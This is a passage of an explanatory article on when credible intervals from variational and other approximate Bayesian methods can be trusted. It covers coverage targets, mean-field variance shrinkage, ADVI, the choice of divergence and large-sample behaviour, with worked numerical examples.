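# When credible intervals from variational and other approximate Bayesian methods can be trusted

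## Credible intervals, coverage and variational inference

Bayesian inference is a method of statistics that expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probability distributions and revises those distributions as data come in. The analyst first chooses a prior, a distribution p(θ) that spreads probability over the possible values of the unknown θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the data y under each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines the two:

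p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. The term p(y), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior's total probability equal one.

A 95% credible interval is a range of values that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Analysts usually either cut 2.5% of the probability off each tail or take the shortest range that contains 95%, and for a normal posterior the two methods give the same interval. A credible interval takes the data as fixed and θ as uncertain, whereas a confidence interval takes θ as fixed and the data as random (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). A 95% confidence procedure must produce intervals that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated data sets, whatever the true value is.

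For many models, nobody can compute the evidence, which is needed to write down the exact posterior. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n observations into K clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is then a sum over all K^n possible assignments of observations to clusters, or about 8 × 10^69 terms for five clusters and 100 observations. Analysts therefore approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution and take a 95% credible interval from that. The interval contains 95% of the simpler distribution's probability, but its probability under the exact posterior and its coverage may both differ from 95%.

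### Three targets for an approximate interval

One standard for a 95% credible interval is agreement with the exact posterior, meaning that the interval holds 95% of the distribution that Bayes' rule defines for the chosen model and prior. Another is prior-averaged coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value when someone repeatedly draws that value from the prior, simulates data from the model, and builds the interval. Frequentist coverage is the same share when the true value stays fixed and only the data change. The stated 95% is called the nominal level, and intervals that contain the truth less often than this have undercoverage, while those that contain it more often have overcoverage.

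These targets differ even with one unknown and one observation. Let θ have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let y come from N(θ, 1). The exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), where the prior pulls the estimate halfway from y to 0. Its standard deviation is 0.707, and 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, so the exact 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.386.

That interval contains 95% of the posterior probability by construction, and its prior-averaged coverage is also exactly 95%. Among simulated pairs of truth and data that share the same y, the truths follow the posterior given y, so 95% of them lie inside the interval. Since this is true for every y, it is also true on average. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this as the "Average Coverage Theorem". The theorem requires averaging over all the parameters, including nuisance parameters,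 which matters in larger models.

At a fixed value of θ, coverage can differ from 95%. The interval contains θ when y/2 lies within 1.386 of it. If we write y as θ plus a standard normal error e, this condition becomes θ − 2.77 ≤ e ≤ θ + 2.77. Coverage is therefore 99.4% at θ = 0, 78% at θ = 2 and 41% at θ = 3. It stays above 95% when θ is within about 1.13 of zero, a range that contains 74% of the prior probability. Averaged over the prior, the shortfall outside this range exactly cancels the surplus inside it. According to *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals (2025)*, any credible interval built from a non-uniform prior covers too often at some values of θ and too seldom at others.

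Three other intervals for the same problem show how little one target says about the rest.

| Interval | Posterior probability inside | Prior-averaged coverage | Coverage at θ = 0 | Coverage at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: y/2 ± 1.386 | 95% | 95% | 99.4% | 78% |
| Half the variance: y/2 ± 0.98 | 83% | 83% | 95% | 48% |
| Confidence interval: y ± 1.96 | 99.4% if y = 0, 74% if y = 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
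| Prior alone: 0 ± 1.96 | 99.4% if y = 0, 74% if y = 3 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The half-variance interval has the right centre but is too narrow, which is the typical fault of a variational fit. At θ = 0 it still covers exactly 95% of the time, so a simulation run only at that value would not detect the problem. The prior interval ignores the data, yet it has exactly the right coverage when averaged over the prior. The ordinary confidence interval has the right coverage at every value of θ but can still be a poor summary of the posterior. After an observation of 3, it contains only 74% of the posterior probability.

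Prior-averaged coverage also depends on the prior being accurate. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data (2010)* describes a laboratory that runs many studies, each with its own true value. The laboratory's credible intervals have correct coverage across studies if the prior matches the distribution that generates those values. If the true values in the example had a standard deviation of 3 instead of the prior's 1, the exact interval would cover about 62% of them.

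### When exact intervals gain frequentist coverage

More data narrow the gap between these targets. With n observations, the posterior in the example has variance 1/(n + 1), and the prior has less influence on its centre as n grows. Coverage at θ = 2 rises from 78% with one observation to 92% with ten and 94.7% with a hundred. The error falls roughly tenfold between ten observations and a hundred. This fits a 1966 result of Hartigan, reported in *The Bayesian Way (2025)*, that the coverage error of a standard credible interval for a single parameter shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

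The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, whose early forms go back to Laplace. It assumes that the model is correct, the number of parameters stays fixed, and the prior does not rule out the true parameter value. The model must also meet technical regularity conditions, such as a likelihood that changes smoothly with θ. Under these conditions, as the amount of data grows, the exact posterior approaches a normal distribution, the prior stops mattering, and the frequentist coverage of credible intervals approaches the nominal level.

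*Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) states the theorem for √n(θ − θ0), the scaled distance from the true value θ0. As the sample size n grows, the posterior of this quantity approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/I(θ0), where I(θ0), the Fisher information, measures how much a single observation reveals about θ. The centre of that distribution varies from one data set to the next, also with variance 1/I(θ0). Because the two variances are equal, credible intervals contain the true value at the stated rate in the limit.

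Haußmann and colleagues illustrate the convergence with a binary variable whose true probability is 0.35 and a mild prior centred on one half. After one observation the posterior still looks like the prior, and after 10,000 it is indistinguishable from the theorem's normal curve. They also warn that the discrepancy may persist in finite samples, particularly when the prior is informative or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the two spreads generally do not match, even with more data.

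These results apply to the exact posterior. An approximation may have the wrong width at any sample size, and *Bend to Mend* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes undercoverage as the usual problem with variational intervals. Wang and Blei proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for variational posteriors, but it does not guarantee that those posteriors have the right width.

### How variational inference works

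Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to reach the exact posterior, generates a long sequence of random draws whose distribution converges to the posterior. Variational inference (VI), also called variational Bayes, uses optimisation instead of sampling. The analyst picks a family of manageable distributions, searches it for the member q closest to the posterior p, and treats q as p. A 95% interval for a parameter runs from the 2.5% point of q to the 97.5% point.

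"Closest" usually means smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q, p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | y)]

Here E_q is the average over values of θ drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments largely determines what kind of interval results. A region where q puts probability and p has almost none adds a lot to the divergence, because the log ratio is large there and is weighted by q. That weighting also means that a region where p has probability and q has almost none adds very little.

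If p is N(0, 1), a normal q with the same mean has a divergence of 0.81 when its standard deviation is twice that of p, and 0.32 when it is half. Minimising the divergence when q cannot match p exactly therefore tends to give a q that is too narrow. Reversing the arguments, so that the average runs over p, swaps the two numbers.

The divergence contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute. VI gets round this by splitting the log of the evidence into two parts:

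log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q, p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(θ, y) − log q(θ)]

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, can never exceed the log evidence, log p(y), because KL(q, p) is never negative. Since log p(y) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO by some amount lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO requires only q and p(θ, y), the prior times the likelihood, which the analyst has already specified.

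We can check the identity in the one-observation example because every term is computable. For y = 2 the log evidence is −2.27. Taking the prior N(0, 1) as q gives an ELBO of −3.42, and the gap of 1.15 is exactly the KL divergence from that q to the posterior. Changing q to the exact posterior, N(1, 1/2), raises the ELBO to −2.27 and closes the gap. In a real problem the log evidence is unknown, so the analyst can't tell from the ELBO how much of a gap remains, and its convergence is no evidence that the intervals are right.

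### The mean-field family and coordinate updates

The most common choice is the mean-field family, in which the parameters are independent under q, so q(θ) = q1(θ1) q2(θ2) ⋯. Some versions make only blocks of parameters independent and allow correlation within each block. Each factor can take any shape, but parameters in different factors are uncorrelated under q.

If two parameters have an exact posterior that is normal, with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ = 0.9, the posterior is a narrow ridge along the line θ1 = θ2. Its density is about 13,000 times lower at (1, −1) than at (1, 1), but an independent q with the correct variances would give the two points equal density. The KL divergence heavily penalizes q for putting mass where the posterior density is low, so the best independent q has smaller variances, which keep most of its mass near the ridge.

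Analysts often fit a mean-field family by coordinate updates. The algorithm holds every factor but one fixed, replaces the remaining factor with its best possible value, moves on to the next, and cycles until the ELBO stops rising. The best value has a simple form:

q_j(θ_j) ∝ exp( E[log p(θ_j | the other parameters, y)] )

The average is taken over the current factors of the other parameters. In the two-parameter example, θ1 given θ2 is normal with mean ρθ2 and variance 1 − ρ². The update therefore sets the mean of q1 to ρ times the current mean of q2, and the variance of q1 to 1 − ρ², which is below the true variance of 1. The factor for θ2 is then updated in the same way. Each full cycle multiplies the remaining error in the means by ρ², so the means converge to the correct values, slowly if the correlation is strong. The variance of each factor does not change after its first update.

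The cycle is not guaranteed to end at the best member of the family. Blei and colleagues ran the algorithm from ten random starting points on one clustering problem and reached a different ELBO each time. They note that this is sometimes harmless, because solutions that differ only in how the clusters are labelled are equivalent for most purposes. In other cases, two runs on the same data can give different intervals.

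### ADVI and the full-rank family

Coordinate updates require someone to derive a formula for each factor in each model. Automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI) removes that work. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference* (Kucukelbir, Tran and colleagues, 2016) describes its implementation in Stan, a program that does the computation for models its users write down. ADVI has four steps.

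1. It transforms every parameter so that it can take any real value. A positive rate, for instance, becomes its logarithm.
2. It takes a normal distribution on the transformed scale as q and writes the slope of the ELBO as an average over q.
3. It rewrites draws from q as shifted and rescaled draws from a standard normal distribution, so that a few random draws, often just one, give an unbiased estimate of the slope.
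4. It climbs the ELBO in small steps along these noisy slopes until the improvement falls below a threshold.

The method applies to models with continuous parameters and a differentiable density. If a model has discrete unknowns, such as cluster labels, the user must first sum over them. To get an interval for a positive rate, the software takes the normal interval for its logarithm and exponentiates the ends, so the interval for the rate need not be symmetric. A different transformation would give a different interval.

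ADVI can fit either a mean-field or a full-rank Gaussian family. The mean-field family gives each parameter an independent normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The full-rank family allows an unrestricted covariance matrix, so q can reproduce correlations between parameters. However, for 1,000 parameters, the full-rank fit has 501,500 numbers to optimise, compared with 2,000 for the mean-field fit.

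Kucukelbir and colleagues compared mean-field and full-rank ADVI on the posterior for the mean of a strongly correlated two-dimensional normal distribution, using 1,000 data points. Both found the correct posterior mean. Full-rank ADVI also reproduced the exact variances of 0.28 and 0.31, while mean-field ADVI gave 0.13 and 0.14. Kucukelbir and colleagues recommend full-rank ADVI when variances and covariances matter, and starting with mean-field ADVI when the aim is prediction, which depends mostly on a good posterior mean. By that advice, mean-field ADVI should not be used for credible intervals, but many people do so anyway because full-rank fits can be prohibitively slow on large data sets.

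### Speed, and what it costs

People accept variational approximations mainly because they are fast. In *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, Schmidt (2026) used MCMC and mean-field ADVI, both in Stan, to fit a model of shoppers' choices to simulated purchases by 40 people across 800 product categories. ADVI was about 107 times faster, taking 152 seconds against 16,298 for MCMC. Its predictions were somewhat worse, with a typical error in the predicted choice probabilities of 0.143 at best, against 0.110 for MCMC. Schmidt compared predictions because the data cannot pin down the model's individual parameters, so the study did not test whether intervals for those parameters would cover the true values.

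Variational inference saves less time on small problems. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) compared methods on the forecasting model Prophet. Mean-field ADVI converged in about 15 seconds, full-rank ADVI in 19 and a modern MCMC sampler in 87. Few analysts would give up exactness to save 72 seconds. Blei and colleagues similarly recommend MCMC for a small data set that took 20 years to collect and calls for precise inferences, and VI for a model of a billion documents that will serve search results.

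*Variational Bayesian Sparse Negative Binomial Regression (2026)* compares variational inference (VI) with MCMC in regression for count data where most coefficients are zero. With 100 observations and ten coefficients, the variational fits took less than 0.1% of the MCMC time, even though the MCMC software ran compiled code and the variational code was plain R. Over simulated data sets, the variational 95% intervals contained the true coefficient between 79% and 92% of the time, depending on the coefficient, and the MCMC intervals between 94% and 100%. Coverage fell to between 14% and 29% for variational fits of a Poisson model, which was wrong for these data because it allows too little variation in the counts. Using VI instead of MCMC therefore lowered coverage by up to about 20 percentage points, and using the wrong model lowered it by far more.

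## How a factorised approximation changes interval widths

In the two-parameter example, coordinate updates gave each parameter a variance of 1 − ρ², compared with an exact posterior variance of 1. This underestimate comes from the mean-field family, so a better optimiser would not remove it. When the exact posterior is normal, we can calculate how much each interval shrinks and which intervals become too wide.

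### The variance of a single parameter

Suppose the exact posterior p is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let Λ be its precision matrix, the inverse of Σ. The best mean-field approximation to a normal posterior is also normal, so we only need its mean m and the variance v_j that it gives each parameter. Up to a constant, the divergence is

KL(q, p) = ½ (m − μ)ᵀ Λ (m − μ) + ½ (Λ_11 v_1 − log v_1) + ½ (Λ_22 v_2 − log v_2) + …

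The first term is zero when m = μ and positive otherwise, so the fit has the right mean. Each variance v_j appears in only one of the other terms, and that term is smallest where its slope, ½ (Λ_jj − 1/v_j), is zero. The best variance is therefore v_j = 1/Λ_jj.

For a normal distribution, 1/Λ_jj is the variance that θ_j would have if we knew all the other parameters. The full posterior variance has a second part:

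Var(θ_j) = 1/Λ_jj + Var(E[θ_j | the other parameters])

The mean-field fit drops the uncertainty in θ_j that comes from not knowing the other parameters. A mean-field interval is therefore as wide as the exact interval would be if the true values of all the other parameters were known. Margossian and Saul (2023) proved in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that, for a normal posterior, the fitted variances are never too large, and at least one is too small unless the parameters are all uncorrelated.

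In the running example of two parameters with correlation ρ, the factorised approximation drops ρ² from the variance of θ1, so the 95% interval narrows from ±1.96 to ±1.96√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 the interval is ±0.85, which contains 61% of the exact posterior probability for θ1.

| Correlation ρ | Interval for θ1 or θ2 | Interval for θ1 + θ2 | Interval for θ1 − θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 83% | 98% |
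| 0.9 | 61% | 46% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 16% | 99% |

Each percentage is the exact posterior probability inside a nominal 95% interval. In linear regression with known noise variance, the posterior covariance does not depend on the observed responses, so the percentages are also the coverage averaged over the prior. If the prior is flat, they are the frequentist coverage at every true parameter value. A weak correlation reduces the coverage of the intervals for θ1 and θ2 only slightly, to 94% at ρ = 0.3.

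### Sums and differences

The last two columns of the table follow from the same fit. The exact variance is 2 + 2ρ for θ1 + θ2 and 2 − 2ρ for θ1 − θ2, where the 2ρ terms come from the covariance. Under q the parameters are independent, so the sum and the difference both have variance 2(1 − ρ²). This is 1 − ρ times the exact value for the sum and 1 + ρ times the exact value for the difference. At ρ = 0.9, the interval for the sum has about a third of its proper width, and the interval for the difference is 38% too wide.

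If the correlation is negative, as is common in regression, the results for the sum and the difference are reversed. When two predictors rise and fall together, such as a person's height and arm span, the data determine the sum of their coefficients well but give little information about how to divide it between them, so the coefficients have a strong negative posterior correlation. A mean-field fit then gives intervals that are too narrow for each coefficient and for their difference, and too wide for their sum.

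### More than two parameters

If p parameters all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, the fitted variance of each one, as a share of its exact variance, is

(1 − ρ)(1 + (p − 1)ρ) / (1 + (p − 2)ρ)

When every pair of parameters in a Gaussian posterior has the same positive correlation ρ, a factorised variational approximation keeps a share 1 − ρ² of each marginal variance if there are two parameters. The share falls towards 1 − ρ as the number of parameters grows. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.75 with two parameters and 0.55 with ten, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls from 91% to 85%. With infinitely many parameters the share would be 0.5 and the coverage 83%.

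Factorisation narrows intervals for totals over many parameters much more than intervals for single parameters. The fitted variance of the sum of all p parameters is (1 − ρ)/(1 + (p − 2)ρ) times the exact one, which goes to zero as p grows. With 100 parameters and a correlation of only 0.1, the interval for a single parameter covers 94% and the interval for the total covers 43%, so an analyst who checked only the individual intervals would find almost nothing wrong.

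*Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella, 2023) measures this worst case with an "uncertainty quantification fraction", the smallest ratio of fitted to exact variance over all weighted sums of the parameters. It equals one divided by the largest eigenvalue of ΣV⁻¹, where V is the covariance matrix of q. In the running example with positive ρ, the fraction is 1 − ρ, which is the ratio for the sum of the parameters. With 100 parameters and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.083.

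They also proved that, for a normal posterior, the number of coordinate updates needed to reach a given accuracy is inversely proportional to this fraction. A mean-field fit that is badly overconfident about some weighted sum is therefore also slow to converge. In the two-parameter example, each cycle multiplies the error in the means by ρ², so cutting that error to a hundredth takes 22 cycles at ρ = 0.9 and about 230 at ρ = 0.99. Slow convergence of coordinate updates is thus a reason to distrust the intervals. The theorem covers only coordinate updates, so it does not apply to the speed of ADVI.

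Goplerud and colleagues applied the measure to mixed models, which are regressions with a separate effect for every level of a category, such as each state where a survey respondent might live. These models often have thousands of correlated effects. Under their assumptions, the underestimation of variance gets worse as the numbers of observations and parameters grow together, so a larger survey with finer categories can have worse intervals than a small one. They propose a family of approximations that keeps some blocks of effects dependent on the rest and treats only the remaining blocks as independent. Its accuracy does not deteriorate as the model grows, and the total computation rises in proportion to the numbers of parameters and observations.

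### A small divergence can hide large errors

A small KL divergence does not mean that the intervals are nearly right. Margossian and Saul showed this using entropy, a measure of a distribution's overall spread. For a mean-field fit to a normal posterior, the divergence KL(q, p) is exactly the entropy of p minus the entropy of q. Shrinking the individual variances lowers the entropy of q, but ignoring the correlations partly offsets this, because independent parameters spread over more of the space than correlated ones.

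In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the shrinkage lowers the entropy by 1.66 and the missing correlation raises it by 0.83, leaving a divergence of 0.83, or 0.42 per parameter. With 100 parameters and the same pairwise correlation, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a total divergence of 2.9, or only 0.03 per parameter. But each fitted variance is about 0.1 times the exact one, compared with 0.19 times for two parameters. Margossian and Saul proved that with equal correlations the divergence per parameter goes to zero as parameters are added, while every variance remains too small by a constant factor. An analyst who judged the fit by its divergence per parameter would therefore conclude that it had improved, even though the variances are less accurate.

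### Predictions can have intervals that are too wide

Predictions from a regression are weighted sums of the coefficients, so mean-field VI can make their intervals too narrow or too wide. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, worked out when each happens. They studied linear regression with known noise variance σ², N training observations and P coefficients with independent normal priors of variance 1/α. For an input x, the predicted mean response is θᵀx, and its exact posterior variance is xᵀΣx. The mean-field fit replaces Σ with V, the diagonal matrix of variances 1/Λ_jj.

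The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions along which the posterior has no correlation. The ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance, averaged over these eigenvectors, is always 1. This is because the ratios add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ΛV, and each of its P diagonal entries is Λ_jj × 1/Λ_jj = 1. In the running example, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference, with ratios 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. A mean-field fit that is too narrow along one eigenvector must therefore be too wide along another.

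It is too wide where the exact posterior is tightest. The posterior precision matrix in this model is XᵀX/σ² plus α times the identity matrix, where X holds the training inputs. The posterior is therefore tightest in the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and that is also where most predictions will be needed if future inputs resemble past ones. The main theorem compares the average variance of the predicted mean over the training inputs:

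Exact posterior: (σ²/N)(P − α tr Σ)

Mean-field fit: (σ²/N)(P − α tr V)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the individual variances. This sum is smaller under mean-field than under the exact posterior, so less is subtracted and the average predictive variance is larger. If the test inputs instead come equally from all directions, the average predictive variance is proportional to the trace, so the mean-field intervals are too narrow.

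The size of the excess depends on the prior. Suppose the posterior in the running example, with ρ = 0.9, came from a regression whose prior gave each coefficient a variance of 2, so that α = 0.5. The mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is then 1.81 times the exact average. If the same posterior had come from a flat prior (α = 0), the two averages would be equal. The excess is large only when there are directions that the data barely inform, as in a model with more coefficients than observations. Because the excess is an average, the mean-field variance can still be too small at particular inputs. In this same regression, it is a tenth of the exact value for an input whose two features are equal.

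### When the fit ignores the data

Odgers and colleagues constructed an extreme case by placing all the training inputs on one line, where every feature has the same value. The data inform one direction, in which the exact posterior has a small variance δ. In every other direction the posterior keeps the prior variance 1/α. The mean-field variance of each coefficient is then

v = 1 / (α + (1/δ − α)/P)

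When the prior variance is 1 and δ = 0.1, a model with two features has v = 0.18, and its interval for the predicted mean at an input on the line is 35% too wide. With 1,024 features, v is 0.99 and the interval is more than three times too wide, almost exactly the width the prior alone would give. The information from the data is spread across so many coefficients that the approximate variance of each one stays close to its prior variance.

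Odgers and colleagues state that v always approaches the prior variance as P grows. That holds if δ stays fixed, which requires the total sum of squares of the training inputs to stay fixed as features are added. If each feature keeps its own scale, the total grows with P, and v stays constant, below the prior variance. The exact variance along the line then falls towards zero, so the mean-field interval still widens relative to the exact one.

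They link this failure to the cold posterior effect, the observation that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with an artificially narrowed posterior. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. In this regression model, that multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. Raising only the likelihood to a power, as a fractional posterior does, would also change the mean.

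In the example above, the temperature that makes mean-field predictions on the line match the exact ones is δ/v, which is 0.55 with two features and 0.10 with 1,024. For inputs at right angles to the line, the exact posterior keeps the prior variance of 1, and the matching temperatures are 5.5 and 1.01. With two features, no single temperature matches the exact predictions for both kinds of input. Simulations by Odgers and colleagues with 10,000 repetitions showed the same pattern. Cooling improved predictions on the line with both two and 1,024 features. At right angles to the line, warming helped with two features, and a temperature of 1 was about best with 1,024.

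Mean-field VI is only one explanation for the cold posterior effect, which other researchers have traced to data augmentation, a wrong likelihood and a wrong prior. Odgers and colleagues accept those explanations and add another, in which the model is correct and the approximation alone makes cooling useful.

### Regression experiments and neural networks

Odgers and colleagues then tested the theory on regressions that fit curves as weighted sums of bell-shaped functions. These models are linear in the weights, so both the exact posterior and the mean-field fit have formulas. The researchers fitted the same data from a simple wave-like curve with 16 functions and then with 1,024. The exact posterior gave very similar predictions in both cases. The mean-field intervals matched it well with 16 functions but were far too wide with 1,024.

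For real data they used several regression data sets from a public repository, with 500 functions and 15 random splits of each data set. They built an out-of-distribution test set by sorting the data on one feature and holding out one end. On each split, they tried 100 temperatures and recorded which one brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones by each of several distance measures. On the training data and on test data from the same distribution, the best temperature was below 1 for every data set and measure, so the mean-field intervals were too wide. The out-of-distribution inputs always needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

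These experiments compared the approximation with the exact posterior and did not measure how often the intervals contain new observations. An interval for a new observation must also allow for the noise σ², which the approximation does not affect here. If the noise is large, an error in the variance of the predicted mean may barely change that interval.

There is less evidence for neural networks, where no formula gives the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues used a mean-field method to train two small networks on the same one-dimensional data, one with 16 units in each layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider credible intervals. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved a stronger result for networks in which the activation function that each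 unit applies to its input is odd, meaning that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. As these networks get wider, the optimal mean-field predictions converge to the prior predictions, but the exact posterior predictions do not.

In one test, the two observed responses were −1 and +1, and networks with more than about 1,000 units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean. The proof does not apply to the widely used ReLU activation, which is not an odd function, and the proof's numerical bounds are too loose to be useful for networks of ordinary width. The paper also shows that a ReLU network can underfit.

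### Why no factorised fit gets everything right

Choosing a different divergence changes which intervals are wrong, but it cannot make them all right. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) considered three measures of uncertainty:

- The marginal variances are the variances of the individual parameters, which set the widths of their intervals.
- The marginal precisions are the diagonal entries Λ_jj of the precision matrix.
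- The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul proved that if the exact posterior has any correlation between parameters, a factorised approximation can get at most one of three quantities right: the marginal variances, the marginal precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix) or the generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix). The theorem holds however the approximation is chosen, and it does not require the posterior to be normal.

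In the running example at ρ = 0.9, q can match only one of the exact marginal variances (1), the marginal precisions (5.26) and the generalised variance (0.19). If q matches the variances, its precisions and generalised variance are all 1. If it matches the precisions, its variances are 0.19 and its generalised variance is 0.036. If it matches the generalised variance, its variances are 0.44 and its precisions are 2.3, all of which are too small.

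The choice of divergence determines which of these fits we get. The table shows the results for the same example, calculated with the formulas that Margossian and colleagues derived for normal posteriors.

| Divergence minimised | What the fit gets right | Variance of each parameter (exact: 1) | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | None of the three | 0.10 | 47% |
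| KL(q, p), the usual choice | Marginal precisions | 0.19 | 61% |
| α-divergence with α = ½ | Generalised variance | 0.44 | 80% |
| KL(p, q) | Marginal variances | 1 | 95% |
| Score-based, averaged over p | None of the three | 1.81 | 99% |

A score-based divergence compares the slopes of log q and log p instead of their values. With strong correlations and three or more parameters, fits that minimise it can have variances of zero or infinity. The α-divergences range from KL(q, p), as α approaches 0, to KL(p, q), as α approaches 1. For any normal posterior with correlated parameters, some α between 0 and 1 gives the right generalised variance. This α is one half in the running example whatever the correlation, but in general it depends on the posterior, so an analyst cannot set it in advance.

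KL(p, q) is the best choice for individual credible intervals, but minimising it requires averages over the exact posterior, which the analyst could not compute. Margossian and colleagues estimated those averages with long MCMC runs, and anyone who has such runs could compute the intervals directly from the draws. They also found the α-divergences hard to minimise numerically, and managed it only for posteriors with at most ten parameters.

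Even with correct marginal variances, a factorised approximation would still give wrong intervals for some other quantities. In the running example, the fit that minimises KL(p, q) gives a 95% interval for the sum that covers 84%, and an interval for the difference that is more than three times too wide.

The conflict disappears if q can represent correlations. A full-rank Gaussian family contains every normal posterior, so it would give the exact answer in the running example. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (2024) extends part of this result to non-normal posteriors. Its theorem assumes that the posterior has elliptical contours and a concave log density, which rules out very heavy tails, and that q comes from a family with spherical symmetry and an unrestricted scale matrix. Minimising KL(q, p) then recovers the exact mean and correlation matrix, and the covariance matrix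 up to one constant factor. Any remaining error multiplies the standard deviation of every weighted sum by the same factor, whereas the mean-field error shrinks some and stretches others. When a full-rank fit takes too much computation, analysts can sometimes recover the lost covariance from the mean-field fit.

### Posteriors that are not normal

The formula 1/Λ_jj is exact only for a normal posterior. Margossian and Saul tested how well it holds for other distributions by running mean-field ADVI on five Bayesian models and one artificial distribution. For the Bayesian models, they computed reference variances from 16,000 MCMC draws. The fitted variances were too small on average in all six cases, and for the Bayesian models the average shrinkage was close to what normal theory predicts from the posterior covariance.

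In a hierarchical model of coaching effects in eight schools, mean-field ADVI overestimated the variance of some parameters, which cannot happen with a normal posterior. Widening every mean-field interval would make the intervals for those parameters worse. The variance was too small for an artificial distribution with two well-separated peaks. The fit covered only one peak, so its variance did not include the distance between the peaks and could be too small by any factor.

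How an analyst writes a model also matters, because it changes the posterior correlations. One version of the eight-schools model expresses each school's effect as a standardised deviation from the overall mean, which reduces these correlations. Margossian and Saul found that the exact posterior's generalised variance in this version was only about 1% larger per parameter than that of the factorised approximation. In another version, they fixed the variance between schools at a small value, which pulls the schools' effects together and makes them highly correlated. The exact generalised variance was then about 40% larger per parameter.

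Margossian and colleagues also tested whether the order of the divergences in the table holds for other models. The fitted variances kept the same order for a logistic regression with 25 parameters, but not for the eight-schools model, for a larger hierarchical model of radon levels in homes, or for a model of changing volatility in a time series. The choice of divergence is therefore a less reliable guide to interval width in hierarchical models than the normal calculation suggests.

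### Which summaries suffer most

An analyst may need a posterior mean, a tail probability or a covariance instead of an interval. Plummer (2026), in *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference*, asked which of these a variational fit distorts most. Let Δ = log(q/p) be the log of the ratio between the fitted and exact densities. For any summary that is the average of a function g(θ), he showed that

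E_p[g] − E_q[g] = −E_q[g⊥ Δ] + terms of order Δ²

Here g⊥ is the part of g that small changes to q within its family cannot reproduce. For a mean-field family, such changes can reproduce any sum of functions that each depend on a single block of parameters, so g⊥ consists of interactions between blocks, such as the product θ1θ2. The error is therefore second order in Δ for summaries that add up contributions from separate blocks, and first order for summaries that depend on how blocks vary together.

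The running example fits this pattern, with an error of ρ in the covariance of θ1 and θ2 and an error of ρ² in the variance of θ1. At ρ = 0.1 these errors are 0.1 and 0.01, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.9 and 0.81, so the variance is only slightly more accurate than the covariance. "Second order" describes how the error behaves when the approximation is nearly right, which is not the case for a strongly correlated posterior.

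A mean-field fit can be correct about one parameter and badly wrong about two parameters jointly. When two parameters have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the exact posterior probability that both exceed their means is 43%, but the mean-field fit gives 25%. For each parameter on its own, the probability of exceeding its mean is 50% under both.

Plummer then considered large samples, where the exact posterior is approximately normal with covariance Σ/n and the fit has covariance V/n. The leading error in the covariance of θ_i and θ_j is Σ_ij/n. He also states a theorem that the error is smaller than order 1/n for summaries that add up over blocks. This cannot be right for variances, because his general expansion gives an error of (Σ_jj − V_jj)/n for the variance of θ_j, and V_jj is smaller than Σ_jj whenever θ_j is correlated with another parameter. In the running example, the exact variance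 is 1/n and the error is ρ²/n, so at ρ = 0.9 the mean-field variance is 19% of the exact one at any sample size.

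## Large samples: when variational intervals become valid

More data correct only some faults of variational intervals. As data accumulate, the exact posterior becomes nearly normal, a shape that a normal q can match. In many models the centre of q also converges to the true parameter value. But mean-field intervals for correlated parameters stay too narrow at every sample size.

### The variational log-likelihood

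Many models contain two kinds of unknown. The number of global parameters θ, such as cluster centres, stays the same as data arrive. The number of local latent variables z, such as the cluster label of each observation, grows with the data. The likelihood of θ alone is a sum over all possible values of z (or an integral, if z is continuous). VI replaces the logarithm of this sum with a lower bound, which Wang and Blei call the variational log-likelihood:

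M(θ) = max over q(z) of E_q[log p(x, z | θ) − log q(z)]

M(θ) is an ELBO for z alone, with θ held fixed. It is lower than the true log-likelihood of the data x, log p(x | θ), by the smallest KL divergence between any allowed q(z) and the exact distribution of z given x and θ.

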